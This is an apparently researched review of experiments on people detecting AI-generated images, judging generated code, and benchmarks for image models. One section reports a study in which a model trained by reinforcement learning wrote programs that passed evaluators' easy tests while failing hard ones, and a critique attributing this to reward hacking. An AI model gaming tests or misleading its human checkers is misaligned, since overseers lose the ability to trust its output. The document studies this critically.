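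The benefit was largest for the most convincing pictures. For pictures that visitors had identified as generated only 30% to 50% of the time, the detection rate was 31 percentage points lower than for new pictures from the same prompts. For pictures identified more than 80% of the time, the difference was 4 points. The 31-point figure relies on hindsight, because it took thousands of visitors' answers to find out which pictures belonged in the 30% to 50% group.

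Selection can also hide differences between models. On the curated portraits the three generators were almost level, with people correctly identifying 76% of Midjourney's, 74% of Stable Diffusion's and 73% of Firefly's. But curation had lowered people's accuracy by about 8 points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly. These figures come from different sets of pictures, so they can't simply be added together, but Midjourney may well have been the most realistic of the three for anyone who used the first picture each produced.

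### Other detection tests

Researchers at Microsoft ran an online quiz called "Real or Not", in which players judged 15 images drawn at random from more than a thousand. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyzes about 287,000 judgements that 12,500 players made in the first week of August 2024. The generated images came from several models, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers mixed easy and difficult ones instead of picking those most likely to fool people.

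Players were right 62% of the time. They would have scored 67% by always answering "AI", because about two-thirds of the images shown were generated. The paper describes the players' score as only slightly better than flipping a coin, which is the wrong comparison for this mix of images. Players could still tell the difference to some extent, since they called 63% of the generated images AI but only about 40% of the photographs.

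The quiz also covered subjects that Kamali and colleagues left out. Players did best on images of people, with 65% correct according to TechSpot, and worst on landscapes. People know what a face should look like, but few could say whether a particular hillside exists. Players did worse than chance on inpainted pictures, which are real photographs with one object replaced by a model. The three images that fooled the most players were all real. Players were right less than 13% of the time about the hardest one, a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan with a helicopter whose blades seemed frozen.

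*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reported the lowest score, in a smaller test. It used 120 deliberately difficult images, with the generated ones carefully chosen from Midjourney's output. The 165 participants took an average of 7.3 seconds per image and got 54% right.

By contrast, people did well on portraits from newer models. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 adults between August 2025 and January 2026. They had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each recreate 70 real portraits, then showed each participant 20 images from the combined set. Average accuracy was 85%. People on computers did 3.65 points better than people on phones, and accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 points a year on phones and 0.2 on computers. The reliability of a visual check therefore depends on the viewer, and perhaps on screen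 size.

| Study | Participants | Generated images | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | 165 | Midjourney, chosen to be difficult | 54% |
| Roca and colleagues | 12,500 | Mixed subjects and generators, easy and hard | 62% |
| Kamali and colleagues, main phase | 37,568 | People, chosen for realism, easiest removed | 75% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% |

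The studies differ in subjects, selection and participants, and any of these could move the score by more than a change of model does, so the scores don't show that image models became less realistic between 2024 and 2025. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 198 of the same portraits to AI models in a follow-up paper, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. They suggest that the task was unusually clean, with one portrait at a time and equal numbers of real and generated ones. They add that people may be learning what generated faces look like, which their data can't test.

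The follow-up also shows that software can now do this particular check. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also called 23% of the real ones AI. Other models were far less reliable. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, answered "AI" for 87% of the images. When each model saw a different set of four labelled examples beforehand, the answer changed at least once for about a quarter of the images, though ordinary variation between runs also contributed.

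Training seems to help mainly by making people less likely to mistake real photographs for generated ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute course and tested them on pictures from the earlier experiment. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall and by 14 on real photographs, which implies a gain of only about 4 on generated images.

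People's confidence is a mixed guide to their accuracy. Kim and Kim found that more confident people did tend to score higher. But ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 125 people, 36 of them with exceptional face-recognition ability, from which the researchers concluded that most people overrate their ability to spot AI faces. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports high confidence and low accuracy among 301 American adults who judged pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in September 2025. That is the newest generator named in any of these tests, so people might do considerably worse with GPT Image 2 and other 2026 generators.

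### Whether a picture meets its brief

People in a detection test don't see the prompt, so they can't tell whether a picture is missing something that was requested. A realistic picture of a cat could pass the test even if the prompt asked for a dog. Conversely, glossy skin can reveal that a portrait was generated but may be exactly what an advertiser wants. The results are therefore good evidence of how often people overlook visible faults, but much weaker evidence of how often they accept a picture that doesn't match the request.

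People who inspect generated images carefully find many defects when the prompt is complicated. For *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that described how several people or objects look and interact, and ran them through Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX. Twenty-nine participants each spent about ten hours examining 600 of the pictures, roughly a minute per picture, marking each defect and choosing a reason for it. After the researchers removed six unreliable participants, most of the remaining 23 found no defect in 154 pictures, or 26%. Only 18 of those 154 showed people or hands, although about half of the 600 did.

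That rate is for difficult prompts and does not measure the models' success on simple ones. Participants looked for things that seemed wrong within the picture, so an image that left out a requested object could still count as free of defects.

In Deng's *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), a model replaced one object in each of 60 photographs with something plausible or implausible. In one picture, a dog became a cat or a toaster. The 59 participants said whether AI had modified each image while their webcams tracked their gaze. They looked at the altered area in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials with edited pictures, but answered correctly in only 841. The size of the edit largely determined whether people looked at it, and its plausibility determined whether they recognized it as false.

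Webcams track gaze imprecisely, and the participants had no description of the original scene. Anyone who had the description and looked at the cat would know it should have been a dog. But a viewer who remembers the description only roughly is in much the same position as Deng's participants, and would find it hard to notice that a model had replaced a requested detail with a sensible alternative.

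*TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested image models on posters, slides and menus that had to include specified text, sometimes a thousand characters or more. Five models drew equally coherent travel illustrations from a short prompt. When the prompt asked for a full travel guide with four destinations, the weaker models dropped sections and garbled words. In a menu by Seedream 5.0 Pro, a price of 12 yuan per skewer became 12 yuan "per portion" when there was more text around it. The lettering was readable, so a customer would have had no reason to suspect an error.

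The researchers checked four specified facts in each of 48 pictures from each of five models. GPT Image 2 got 189 of its 192 facts right and Nano Banana Pro got 191. Boogu-Image Turbo, an open-weight model, did much worse. Of its 21 pictures with nearly perfect lettering, 15 had a word or number that was wrong or attached to the wrong item. Checking only whether the text looked clean would have missed all of these errors. But the best image models of 2026 passed a strict check almost every time, so their apparent skill with text doesn't depend on lenient viewers, at least for a few key facts per picture.

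None of these experiments shows people a prompt and a picture for a few seconds and then counts the mismatches they miss, which would be the most direct test of whether judging at a glance makes image models seem more capable than they are.

### How far raters agree

If people disagreed widely about whether a picture matches its prompt, it would make little sense to talk about how often they are wrong. Researchers usually measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

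α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In the *TextCanvasBench* study, three raters scored each of 900 pictures while looking at the full prompt and the required text. Alpha ranged from 0.62 for layout and style to 0.78 for the quality of the lettering, both on the English prompts. The raters agreed fairly well, and they agreed more about whether letters were well formed than about whether a design followed instructions.

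How much raters agree depends heavily on their task. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 108,000 ratings of pictures from four older models, using several rating methods on the same prompts. When raters gave each picture a single score for how well it matched the prompt, alpha was as low as 0.36 for one model. When they marked the prompt word by word, alpha was between 0.66 and 0.82. When they chose which of two pictures matched better, alpha was below 0.5 in half of the comparisons. This matters for preference arenas, which are public rankings built from such votes.

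The rating method also affected which model seemed worst. On one set of prompts, Imagen had the lowest average when raters gave a single score, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest when they answered separate questions about each picture. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, had the highest average on that set, but the difference between it and Google's Muse was not statistically significant.

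Other teams had to work to get their raters to agree. The raters for *EVALALIGN* (2024) went through nine rounds of practice before they reached 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters. For *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), three people scored how well each picture matched its prompt, and the researchers collected more ratings whenever the scores differed by two points or more on a five-point scale. So the more reliable judgements of pictures come from trained people working through a list, which takes much longer than glancing at each picture.

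Some disagreement remains because raters know different things. Wiles and colleagues found that people judged images inconsistently when the prompt required specialized knowledge, as with "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf". A rater who has never seen the Scottish soft drink can confirm that a bottle is on a shelf, but not that it is Irn-Bru.

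## Experiments on people judging generated code

In the example of the two equal generators, an expert spent 15 minutes on each program and never accepted a bad one. Real programmers are less strict. In two experiments that measured the rate, they accepted between 30% and 48% of the faulty programs or answers they saw. Visitors to the website of Kamali and colleagues mistook 24% of the generated pictures for photographs. These figures come from different tasks, so they can't show whether people judge code or images more strictly, but they cast doubt on the assumption that people are stricter about code.

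### Programmers reading ChatGPT's answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They gave 517 questions from the site to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and checked its answers sentence by sentence. They found errors in 52% of the answers.

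The code in these answers usually looked like proper code. About 98% of the examples had valid syntax, and the mistakes were typically in the logic or in how the code called other software. For instance, ChatGPT might write a loop that repeats while a number is both below 0 and above 10, so it never runs.

Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, in a total of 56 pairs. They failed to recognize a wrong answer 39% of the time, even though all of them copied code from at least one answer into an editor to test it, and seven looked up unfamiliar terms or read documentation. Kabir and colleagues observed that people often missed errors when checking an answer required a full programming environment or a long search through documentation. The difficulty of checking seems to affect how many faults people miss from one piece of code to another, as well as between code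 and pictures.

The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. That figure should be compared with the share of wrong answers among all the ChatGPT answers they saw. In the full set of 517, about half were wrong. Participants liked ChatGPT's answers for being thorough, polite and well organized, and one said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Seven of the twelve said they had accepted wrong answers because the explanations were clear and the solutions readable, and six cited their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between expertise and missed errors, though with twelve people they could have detected only a strong one.

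A well-written wrong answer is perhaps the closest thing in programming to an attractive image with a flaw. The comparison is limited because these readers liked the answers partly for the English around the code, and on the whole they weren't fooled. They rated the human answers clearly higher for correctness and preferred them 65% of the time.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the 52% figure is out of date. The 39% figure depends on the readers as well as the model, so it may be less outdated. If Iyengar's result for unit tests also holds for human readers, the wrong answers that models still give in 2026 are harder to catch than those from 2023.

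### Ten minutes with each program

A year later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people better conditions for checking in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce what people approve of. The researchers recruited ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who had experience programming in Python. Each student had ten minutes to decide whether a generated solution to a programming problem was correct, and could write their own tests and run the program. Students earned more for correct verdicts, and most for those given with full confidence.

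The problems came from APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming puzzles with about 34 tests per problem. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

The experiment compared two versions of one small model. The first was trained to imitate correct solutions. The second had the same training followed by reinforcement learning, in which it earned a reward for each program that passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward as a simple proxy for human approval because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple ones. The correlation between the reward and a student's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two students' verdicts. A program's actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with a student's verdict, so it predicted the verdict less well than the reward did.

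| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs that the students passed | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Students approved a share of the second model's programs that was 14 percentage points higher than for the first model, while the share that were correct hardly changed. They spent slightly longer on the second model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort. Nine of the ten students made more errors on these programs, although with so few people the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

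Wen and colleagues read the programs and the students' comments to find out why. Faulty programs from the first model typically failed the first test a student tried, while those from the second could pass all three to five of the student's tests. In one pair of faulty programs, the second model's version passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, against 58% for the first model's, but it passed every test the student tried. The second model also wrote more tangled code with fewer named parts, which led students to rely less on reading the code and more on their own tests. It made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

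Selecting programs by their results on easy tests resembles curating images. It raised false acceptances by 18 points. When Kamali and colleagues picked the most realistic pictures, people's accuracy fell by 8 to 19 points, depending on the generator. Both selections favored qualities that a hurried judge would notice.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without doing the task better. They fixed the bugs in one of the study's experiments and did not find the original effect. The study is therefore now poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people.

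The disputed training matters less to the question of how strictly people judge code. The 29.6% figure is for programs from before that training stage. The 47.9% figure shows what can happen when a program handles the easy cases but fails on the hard ones, whatever the cause. Ten capable students passed nearly half of such programs, although they had nine minutes for each, could run the code and had money at stake.

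### When voters can run the program

The students in that experiment had to decide whether a program was correct. People on a preference arena only choose which of two programs they prefer, and until recently they mostly had to choose by reading the code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents an arena that runs both programs and shows the results side by side. A visitor types a request, gets programs from two unnamed language models, and can then click through the resulting web pages or games, edit the code and vote. The site shows neither result until both are ready, so that nobody votes for a program because it arrived first.

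The researchers gathered 14,123 conversations over five months in 2025. They kept 4,731 votes after excluding conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which nobody ran any code. One example compares two programs written in response to a request for a photo gallery. Both look reasonable as text, but when they are run, one produces a working grid of pictures and the other falls short.

Zhuo and colleagues analyzed only votes from people who could see the programs run, so the data don't show how the same people would have voted without seeing the results. The researchers measured the effect of execution indirectly, with AI models as judges. Each judge predicted whether the voter had preferred the first program, the second or neither, once from the code alone and once with the results as well, including screenshots. Of the 15 judges, 13 predicted better with the results, by an average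 of about 5 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 55% to 64%, and that of the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 59% to 66%. On requests for diagrams, Qwen improved from 56% to 77%. Two InternVL3 models did worse with the results, by 8 and 10 points, which the researchers attribute to trouble handling pictures and text together.

Some of this improvement was inevitable, because a judge who sees what the voter saw is more likely to agree with the voter. It still shows that the votes depended on things the judges couldn't work out from the code, though not necessarily on whether the code was correct. For a diagram or a web page, much of what execution adds is a picture, and people may judge it much as they judge any other picture.

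The time voters spent supports this suspicion. In 72% of the 5,557 sessions the researchers analyzed, the person used the running program for 30 seconds or less, and in only 5.5% for more than two minutes. The typical session involved about six clicks. That is enough to see whether a page loads and its main button works, but it wouldn't have exposed a fault like the email mix-up in Karpathy's menu app. In one session the researchers followed in detail, the user asked for a program to plan events, entered a test event and saw that the form worked. The user then asked for more emojis because the design was "very boring looking".

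The votes seem reliable as statements of preference. Two programmers with more than five years' experience repeated 470 of the comparisons, with up to ten minutes for each. They agreed with the original voters 80% and 86% of the time, and with each other 83%. After correction for chance, agreement between the experts and the voters was 0.61 and 0.72. Using a similar measure, Wiles and colleagues found agreement below 0.5 in half of their comparisons between pairs of pictures, so people may agree about running programs at least as well as they do about images. But the experts saw the same screens as the voters, so an attractive design could have swayed both groups.

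Zhuo and colleagues also found that their ranking of models had a correlation of 0.68 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on text without running it. The correlation was 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a benchmark that scores Python programs by running them. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the benchmark covering only one language. Another possible reason is that voters, whether or not they can run the code, reward qualities that tests don't measure. With only ten models in the ranking, the difference could also be due to chance.

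### How much faster developers think they are

People form an impression of a tool from many outputs, and they can judge each output strictly while still overrating the tool. The best-known example is a randomized trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had each worked on a large public software project, for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the Claude models of early 2025.

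| | Completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

If a task took 100 minutes without AI, it took about 119 with it, and the developers believed afterward that it had taken 80. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at around 0.6, whether or not they could use AI, so they misjudged the tool's effect rather than time in general.

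These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. Under the simple model of checking, a low pass rate should make a generator look weak, but this one looked strong anyway. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and work that feels easier may also feel quicker, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

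The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers also worked on projects of over a million lines that they knew well, where AI could help least. The researchers warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

It is also out of date as a measure of the tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers took part again and finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, while 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them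 without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The developers were wrong in early 2025 to believe that AI saved them time. That belief may well be true now, but nobody has a good estimate of how much time AI saves.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a newer design, in which everyone gets the same task. Each participant had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's final result. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps. But the score is the program's speed, so nobody's impression of the code affects it.

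### What developers report

Surveys record perceived capability directly, and developers' reports have become very favorable. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When respondents estimated how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The value estimates are lower partly because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an elaborate chart.

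METR doubts the size of these numbers. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions about value. The researchers could look at public work by two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

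Use of AI tools has grown along with these beliefs. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 44% of the developers in its annual survey used them in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. A developer can use a tool daily without trusting it, and check everything it produces. In 2023, ten of the twelve programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues stressed that people should verify ChatGPT's answers before using them, yet the group missed 39% of the wrong answers.

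### Why plausible code is hard to review

The software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis offers an explanation in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026). Somebody who changes an unfamiliar program by hand has to understand it first. If they don't, the change won't work, and they learn that they haven't understood the program. When an AI agent writes a change that passes the automatic tests, the reviewer can approve it without understanding it and may never realize that they didn't.

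Reviewers therefore have to judge their own understanding, and psychologists have found that people do this poorly. People with little skill tend to overrate it, and in one study students thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers far better than they did. Spinellis adds that a language model writes whatever is most likely to come next, so its faulty code tends to look like correct code. A human programmer's mistake is more likely to look odd to a colleague who thinks differently. People who work with automated systems also tend to accept wrong suggestions and to overlook what a system has left out, such as a test.

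Spinellis argues mostly by analogy, since the psychological studies he draws on weren't about reviewing code. The experiments support parts of his argument. Wen and colleagues found that the more misleading programs lacked the mistakes that students looked for first. Similarly, Deng found that people recognized an altered object in a picture mainly if it was implausible. But Spinellis expects junior programmers to be at greater risk, and Kabir and colleagues found no such pattern in their small group. They also found that GPT-3.5 made blunders that a human programmer hardly ever would, so generated code has not always been as plausible as Spinellis describes, though it has probably become more so.

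At work, though, reviewers have colleagues, no ten-minute limit and some responsibility for the consequences. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using about 300 million activity records. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Programmers' productivity rose more than the firms' software output, because changes piled up at review.

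So professional reviewers do not approve agents' work automatically. The records can't show how many faults they missed, or whether they send more of it back because it is worse, because each change is larger, or because they trust it less. But the records do suggest that the effort of checking code, which Appenzeller and colleagues made central to their 2022 forecast, still holds firms back four years later.

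### Checked and unchecked output

The table repeats the earlier example with measured rates in place of the invented ones. The generators still meet the request 25% of the time. The rate for pictures is based on the five-second result from Kamali and colleagues, and the rates for programs on the two results from Wen and colleagues. The table assumes that nobody rejects good work.

| Check | Time per attempt | Bad attempts passed | All attempts passed | Time per accepted output | Good share of accepted outputs |
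|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at a picture | 5 seconds | 23% | 42% | 12 seconds | 59% |
| Test a program, first model | 9 minutes | 30% | 47% | 19 minutes | 53% |
| Test a program, second model | 9 minutes | 48% | 61% | 15 minutes | 41% |

An accepted program still takes roughly 80 to 100 times as much checking as an accepted picture. But the difference in strictness disappears, and the code generator would now appear to succeed slightly more often than the image generator. The comparison is rough, because spotting a generated picture is a different task from spotting a departure from the request. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a person who inspects a program for a few minutes judges much more strictly than one who glances at a picture.

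If code nevertheless seemed worse than pictures in 2022, one reason may be that people keep running a program after they accept it, and each new input is another test. If each use of a faulty program had a one in five chance of exposing the fault, only 11% of the faulty programs that the students accepted would still seem to work after ten uses. The 48% in the last row would shrink to 5%, and 87% of the programs that still seemed to work would be good ones. The small benefit of unlimited viewing time in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues suggests that looking at a picture again reveals much less.

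The contrast between pictures and code may therefore depend as much on how people use them as on what they are. In 2022 people needed most generated programs to work but only needed to look at most generated pictures. But a prototype that someone demonstrates once and abandons gets little more checking than a blog illustration, and its author may remember it as a success. Some pictures are also tested strictly, such as a generated wiring diagram that an electrician works from.

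## How image benchmarks change the score

Most of the scores that researchers publish for image models are little help in judging whether a model can draw a correct wiring diagram. One widely used score doesn't measure whether pictures match their prompts, so shuffling the pictures among the prompts would not change it. Others measure which of two pictures people prefer, whether software can find the requested objects, or whether every detail is right. One model from 2025 scores from 4% to 93%, depending on the test.

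### Comparing sets of pictures

For nearly a decade, researchers have mostly compared image generators by their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a large set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones. Inception-v3, a neural network that learned to sort photographs into the categories of a collection called ImageNet, converts each picture into 2,048 numbers called features. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, give the formula as

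FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ is the average of the features and Σ is their covariance, which measures how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The subscripts stand for real and generated pictures, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula is the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A lower FID is better, and a model can score badly either because its pictures look wrong on average or because they vary too little.

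FID's formula doesn't include the prompt. If requests for cats and dogs were equally common, a model that drew a cat for every dog request and a dog for every cat request would have an FID no worse than a model that always drew the right animal. FID also can't measure the quality of a single image, because a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images.

At best, FID measures realism and variety. *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) reports that FID's creators found it agreed with human judgement, but later comparisons were much less favorable. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) reports a correlation of −0.029 between FID and human scores for realism, where perfect agreement would be −1. That comparison must have covered very few models, because a correlation of −0.609 for another metric was not statistically significant.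 *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) tested 17 metrics and found that no common metric using Inception's features correlated strongly with human judgement, except on a set of very simple images.

FID also gave GANs, an older type of generator, overly favorable scores relative to diffusion models, which caused much of its mismatch with human ratings. The standard score therefore probably understated how good diffusion pictures looked in 2022, and the public's high opinion of those models came from the pictures rather than from FID.

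One problem is that Inception's features are closely tied to the ImageNet categories. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues lowered FID substantially by matching the mix of categories in the generated set to that in the real set, without improving any of the images.

By 2026, FID no longer worked as a measure of realism. Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet's training photographs with other real photographs from the same collection and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score better, at 1.5 or less, and a model that the researchers trained to minimize FID reached 0.72, yet people can still clearly tell generated pictures from real ones. Averaged over six different networks, images from the researchers' best model were 1.89 times as far from the training photographs as the other real photographs were. *The Fault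 in Our Metrics* (2026) argues that changing the network isn't enough to fix the score. A version that uses a newer network still ranked one model above another that had better fidelity and covered more of the variety in real pictures.

### Voting between two pictures

Preference arenas ask people instead. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one of them. The site picks two models at random and gives both the same prompt, and visitors choose the picture that better reflects it without knowing which model made which. The votes determine each model's Elo rating, a system that chess players also use. On the usual Elo scale, model A should beat model B with probability

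*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R* is a model's rating. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* had GPT Image 2 in third place with 1171 and Google's Nano Banana Pro in eleventh with 1100, which implies that GPT Image 2 would win 60% of their contests. Against DALL-E 2, the 2022 model with a rating of 542, it would win 97%.

A rating can't show how often a model meets the request. If a prompt asks for 35 marbles and the two pictures have 31 and 38, one of them still wins. The numbers also have no fixed meaning. GPT Image 2's rating on Artificial Analysis fell from 1339 in June to 1171 in September, but its lead over GPT Image 1.5 only shrank from 74 points to 66. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, a newcomer, was level with GPT Image 1.5 in June but 85 points behind it by September. Early voters may have rated it too highly, or the prompts or the voters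 may have changed.

Developers still treat these ratings as a measure of progress. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the previous model on Arena's leaderboard, which would mean winning 61% of head-to-head comparisons. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the gap between the same two models was 45 points, which would mean winning 56%.

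Voters look at each picture too briefly to check much detail. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they each chose one picture from each of 60 pairs. The participants could see the prompt, had no time limit and were told to judge carefully. On average, they took 11 seconds per choice but looked at the picture they chose for only 2.3 seconds and at the other for 2.1. Reading the prompt presumably took up much of the remaining time.

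In two seconds, a person can notice an ugly face but probably can't count a crowd. The researchers had also removed pairs with severe faults, so participants were mostly choosing between two good pictures, and they reported low confidence in about one choice in six. *HPSv3* (2025), which presents a collection of human preferences, describes one comparison between a photograph and a generated picture that took people 5.7 seconds on average, though the fastest answered in under a second.

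People slow down when the task requires it. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers rated two charts separately against an analytical question and then chose between them, spending an average of 148 seconds on each pair.

### Checking objects, colors and positions

Unlike an arena, an object check can fail both pictures. *GenEval* (2023), one of the most widely used checks of this kind, has 553 short prompts that ask for one or two objects, a color, a number from two to four, or a position such as "left of". According to *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the original uses a detector trained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, to draw a box around each object it recognizes. Software then counts the boxes and compares their coordinates to determine which object is above or beside the other. CLIP, a model that matches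 pictures with words, identifies the color inside each box.

This check can reject correct pictures. If a picture correctly shows a suitcase under a table, the boxes around the two objects overlap so much that the software is likely to mark the position wrong. Still, when GenEval came out, it agreed with human judges on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the judges were unanimous.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether this was still true by collecting over 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight models. Three people looked at each picture and said whether it matched the prompt.

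| Model | GenEval's detector | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

People judged Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) the best of these models, but the detector ranked it below Bagel and Qwen-Image. The detector must have rejected at least 19% of Nano Banana's good pictures. It also missed about two-fifths of the improvement since Stable Diffusion 2.1. Newer models draw objects from angles and in settings that are rare in COCO, where a dining table usually has chairs or people around it. The detector mistook one of Bagel's tables for a bench.

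*EPIC* (2026) found the same problem in pictures from its own image-generation method. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged that 190 met the requirements. It didn't re-examine any that had passed, so the result shows how harsh GenEval's detector was but not how many bad pictures it passed.

The human scores also give the failure rate for images that the 2022 forecast by Appenzeller and colleagues lacked. People judged that Stable Diffusion 2.1, released that December, failed 57.5% of these very simple prompts. Anyone who thought AI had already mastered pictures must have been using less specific prompts, picking the best of several attempts, or overlooking mistakes.

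By 2025 GenEval had become too easy. People judged 96.7% of Nano Banana's pictures correct when a language model had first added detail to the prompts, a common practice. Kamath and colleagues therefore wrote 800 harder prompts for GenEval 2. Each contains three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, numbers or relations). One of the longest describes "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". People checked every atom separately, and a picture passed only if all of them were right.

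Nano Banana got 84.4% of the atoms right but only 31.0% of the whole pictures. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got about 36% of the pictures right, so all-or-nothing scoring accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two scores. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 33.7% of the atoms and 2.5% of the pictures right. The models were good at drawing objects but worse at counting them, placing them, and showing one animal chasing or playing with another.

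GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a language model that can read images. The model answers one question about each atom, and the score, called Soft-TIFA, is the average probability the model gives to the right answers. Soft-TIFA is higher for a correct picture than for an incorrect one about 94.5% of the time. Kamath and colleagues hope the score will stay closer to human judgement than the old detector did, because questions about one atom at a time seem to be less sensitive to changes in how image generators draw.

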